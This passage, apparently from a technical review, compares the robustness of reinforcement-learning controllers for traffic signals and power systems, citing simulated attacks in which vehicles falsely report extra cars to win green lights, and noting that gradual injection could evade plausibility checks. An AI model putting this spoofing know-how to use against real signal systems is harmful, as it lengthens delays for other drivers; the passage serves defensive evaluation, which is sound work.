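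For this controller, what the attacker could alter mattered much more than what the attacker knew. Training against unrestricted errors would prepare the controller for a much stronger attacker than the one in this threat model, and would probably make it overly cautious. An adversary that always reports the maximum would take little compute and could be used to start training, though the hardened controller might have a different weakness. Saleh and colleagues did not test any defence.

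The average does not show which drivers waited longer because of the attack. With ten false vehicles per lane, the wait fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.7 on the attacker's road and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 on the other roads. The controller gave the attacker's road a green light 66 percent of the time, up from 46 percent.

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, found a similar pattern on a simulated network of 30 signals in Monaco. Thirty of the 493 vehicles colluded, and each could pose as up to ten vehicles. Their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while the other vehicles' average rose from 25.3 to 40.9. Always claiming to be ten vehicles cut the colluders' wait nearly as much, to 2.0 seconds.

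Checking whether the reports are physically plausible could stop the crudest attacks. A lane carries roughly one vehicle every two seconds, so its queue can't grow by 20 vehicles in the 10 seconds between decisions. An attacker could get around this check by adding the false vehicles gradually. Saleh and colleagues therefore recommend testing any such defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

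### How the settings differ

| Setting | Time scale | Cost of a wrong action | Fallback | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission grid | Five minutes per decision, seconds in a cascade | Regional blackout | Operators and automatic protection, if there is time | Sound physics for line flows, but simplified grids and synthetic demand |
| Feeder voltage | One hour per decision in the 2026 study | Poor voltage for local customers, equipment wear | Fixed local rules for each device | Sound physics, but needs an accurate feeder map |
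| Virtual power plant | Minutes per dispatch | Lost revenue, disturbed voltage, or a missed attack | Ignore suspect units and return them to local settings | Same as for feeders, and the company may have no map |
| Frequency control | Seconds or less | Widespread disconnections | Automatic response of other generators | Simple equations, but sensitive to device settings |
| Traffic signals | About ten seconds per decision | Delay | Fixed-time plan | Depends on how people drive |

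All the voltage, virtual-power-plant, frequency and traffic results come from simulation. The "real" environment in *Sim2Signal* is also simulated. Its two traffic simulators differed by up to 19 seconds in average travel time after calibration, with no fault present. The difference between a simulator and a real street could well be larger.

Traffic signals are probably the safest of these settings for a first field trial. The controller in Saleh and colleagues' study can choose only among signal phases that keep conflicting traffic apart, so a false report can cause a long wait but can't give crossing streams a green light at the same time. A fixed-time plan can serve as a fallback, and false data can't affect it because it needs no measurements. Most fallbacks on a power grid need at least some accurate readings.

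However, falling back too readily gives up the shorter delays that a learned controller can provide. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a learned controller reduced delays by 11 to 31 percent compared with a well-tuned conventional controller that responds to detectors. At the Cologne junction, the average wait under the fixed-time plan was 38.9 seconds, longer than under the learned controller even with 20 false vehicles per lane. In Bullhead City, noisy detectors made the learned controller six times slower than the fixed-time plan. An operator should therefore measure how both perform at each junction, including the wait on the worst-served road, before deciding when an alarm should trigger the switch.
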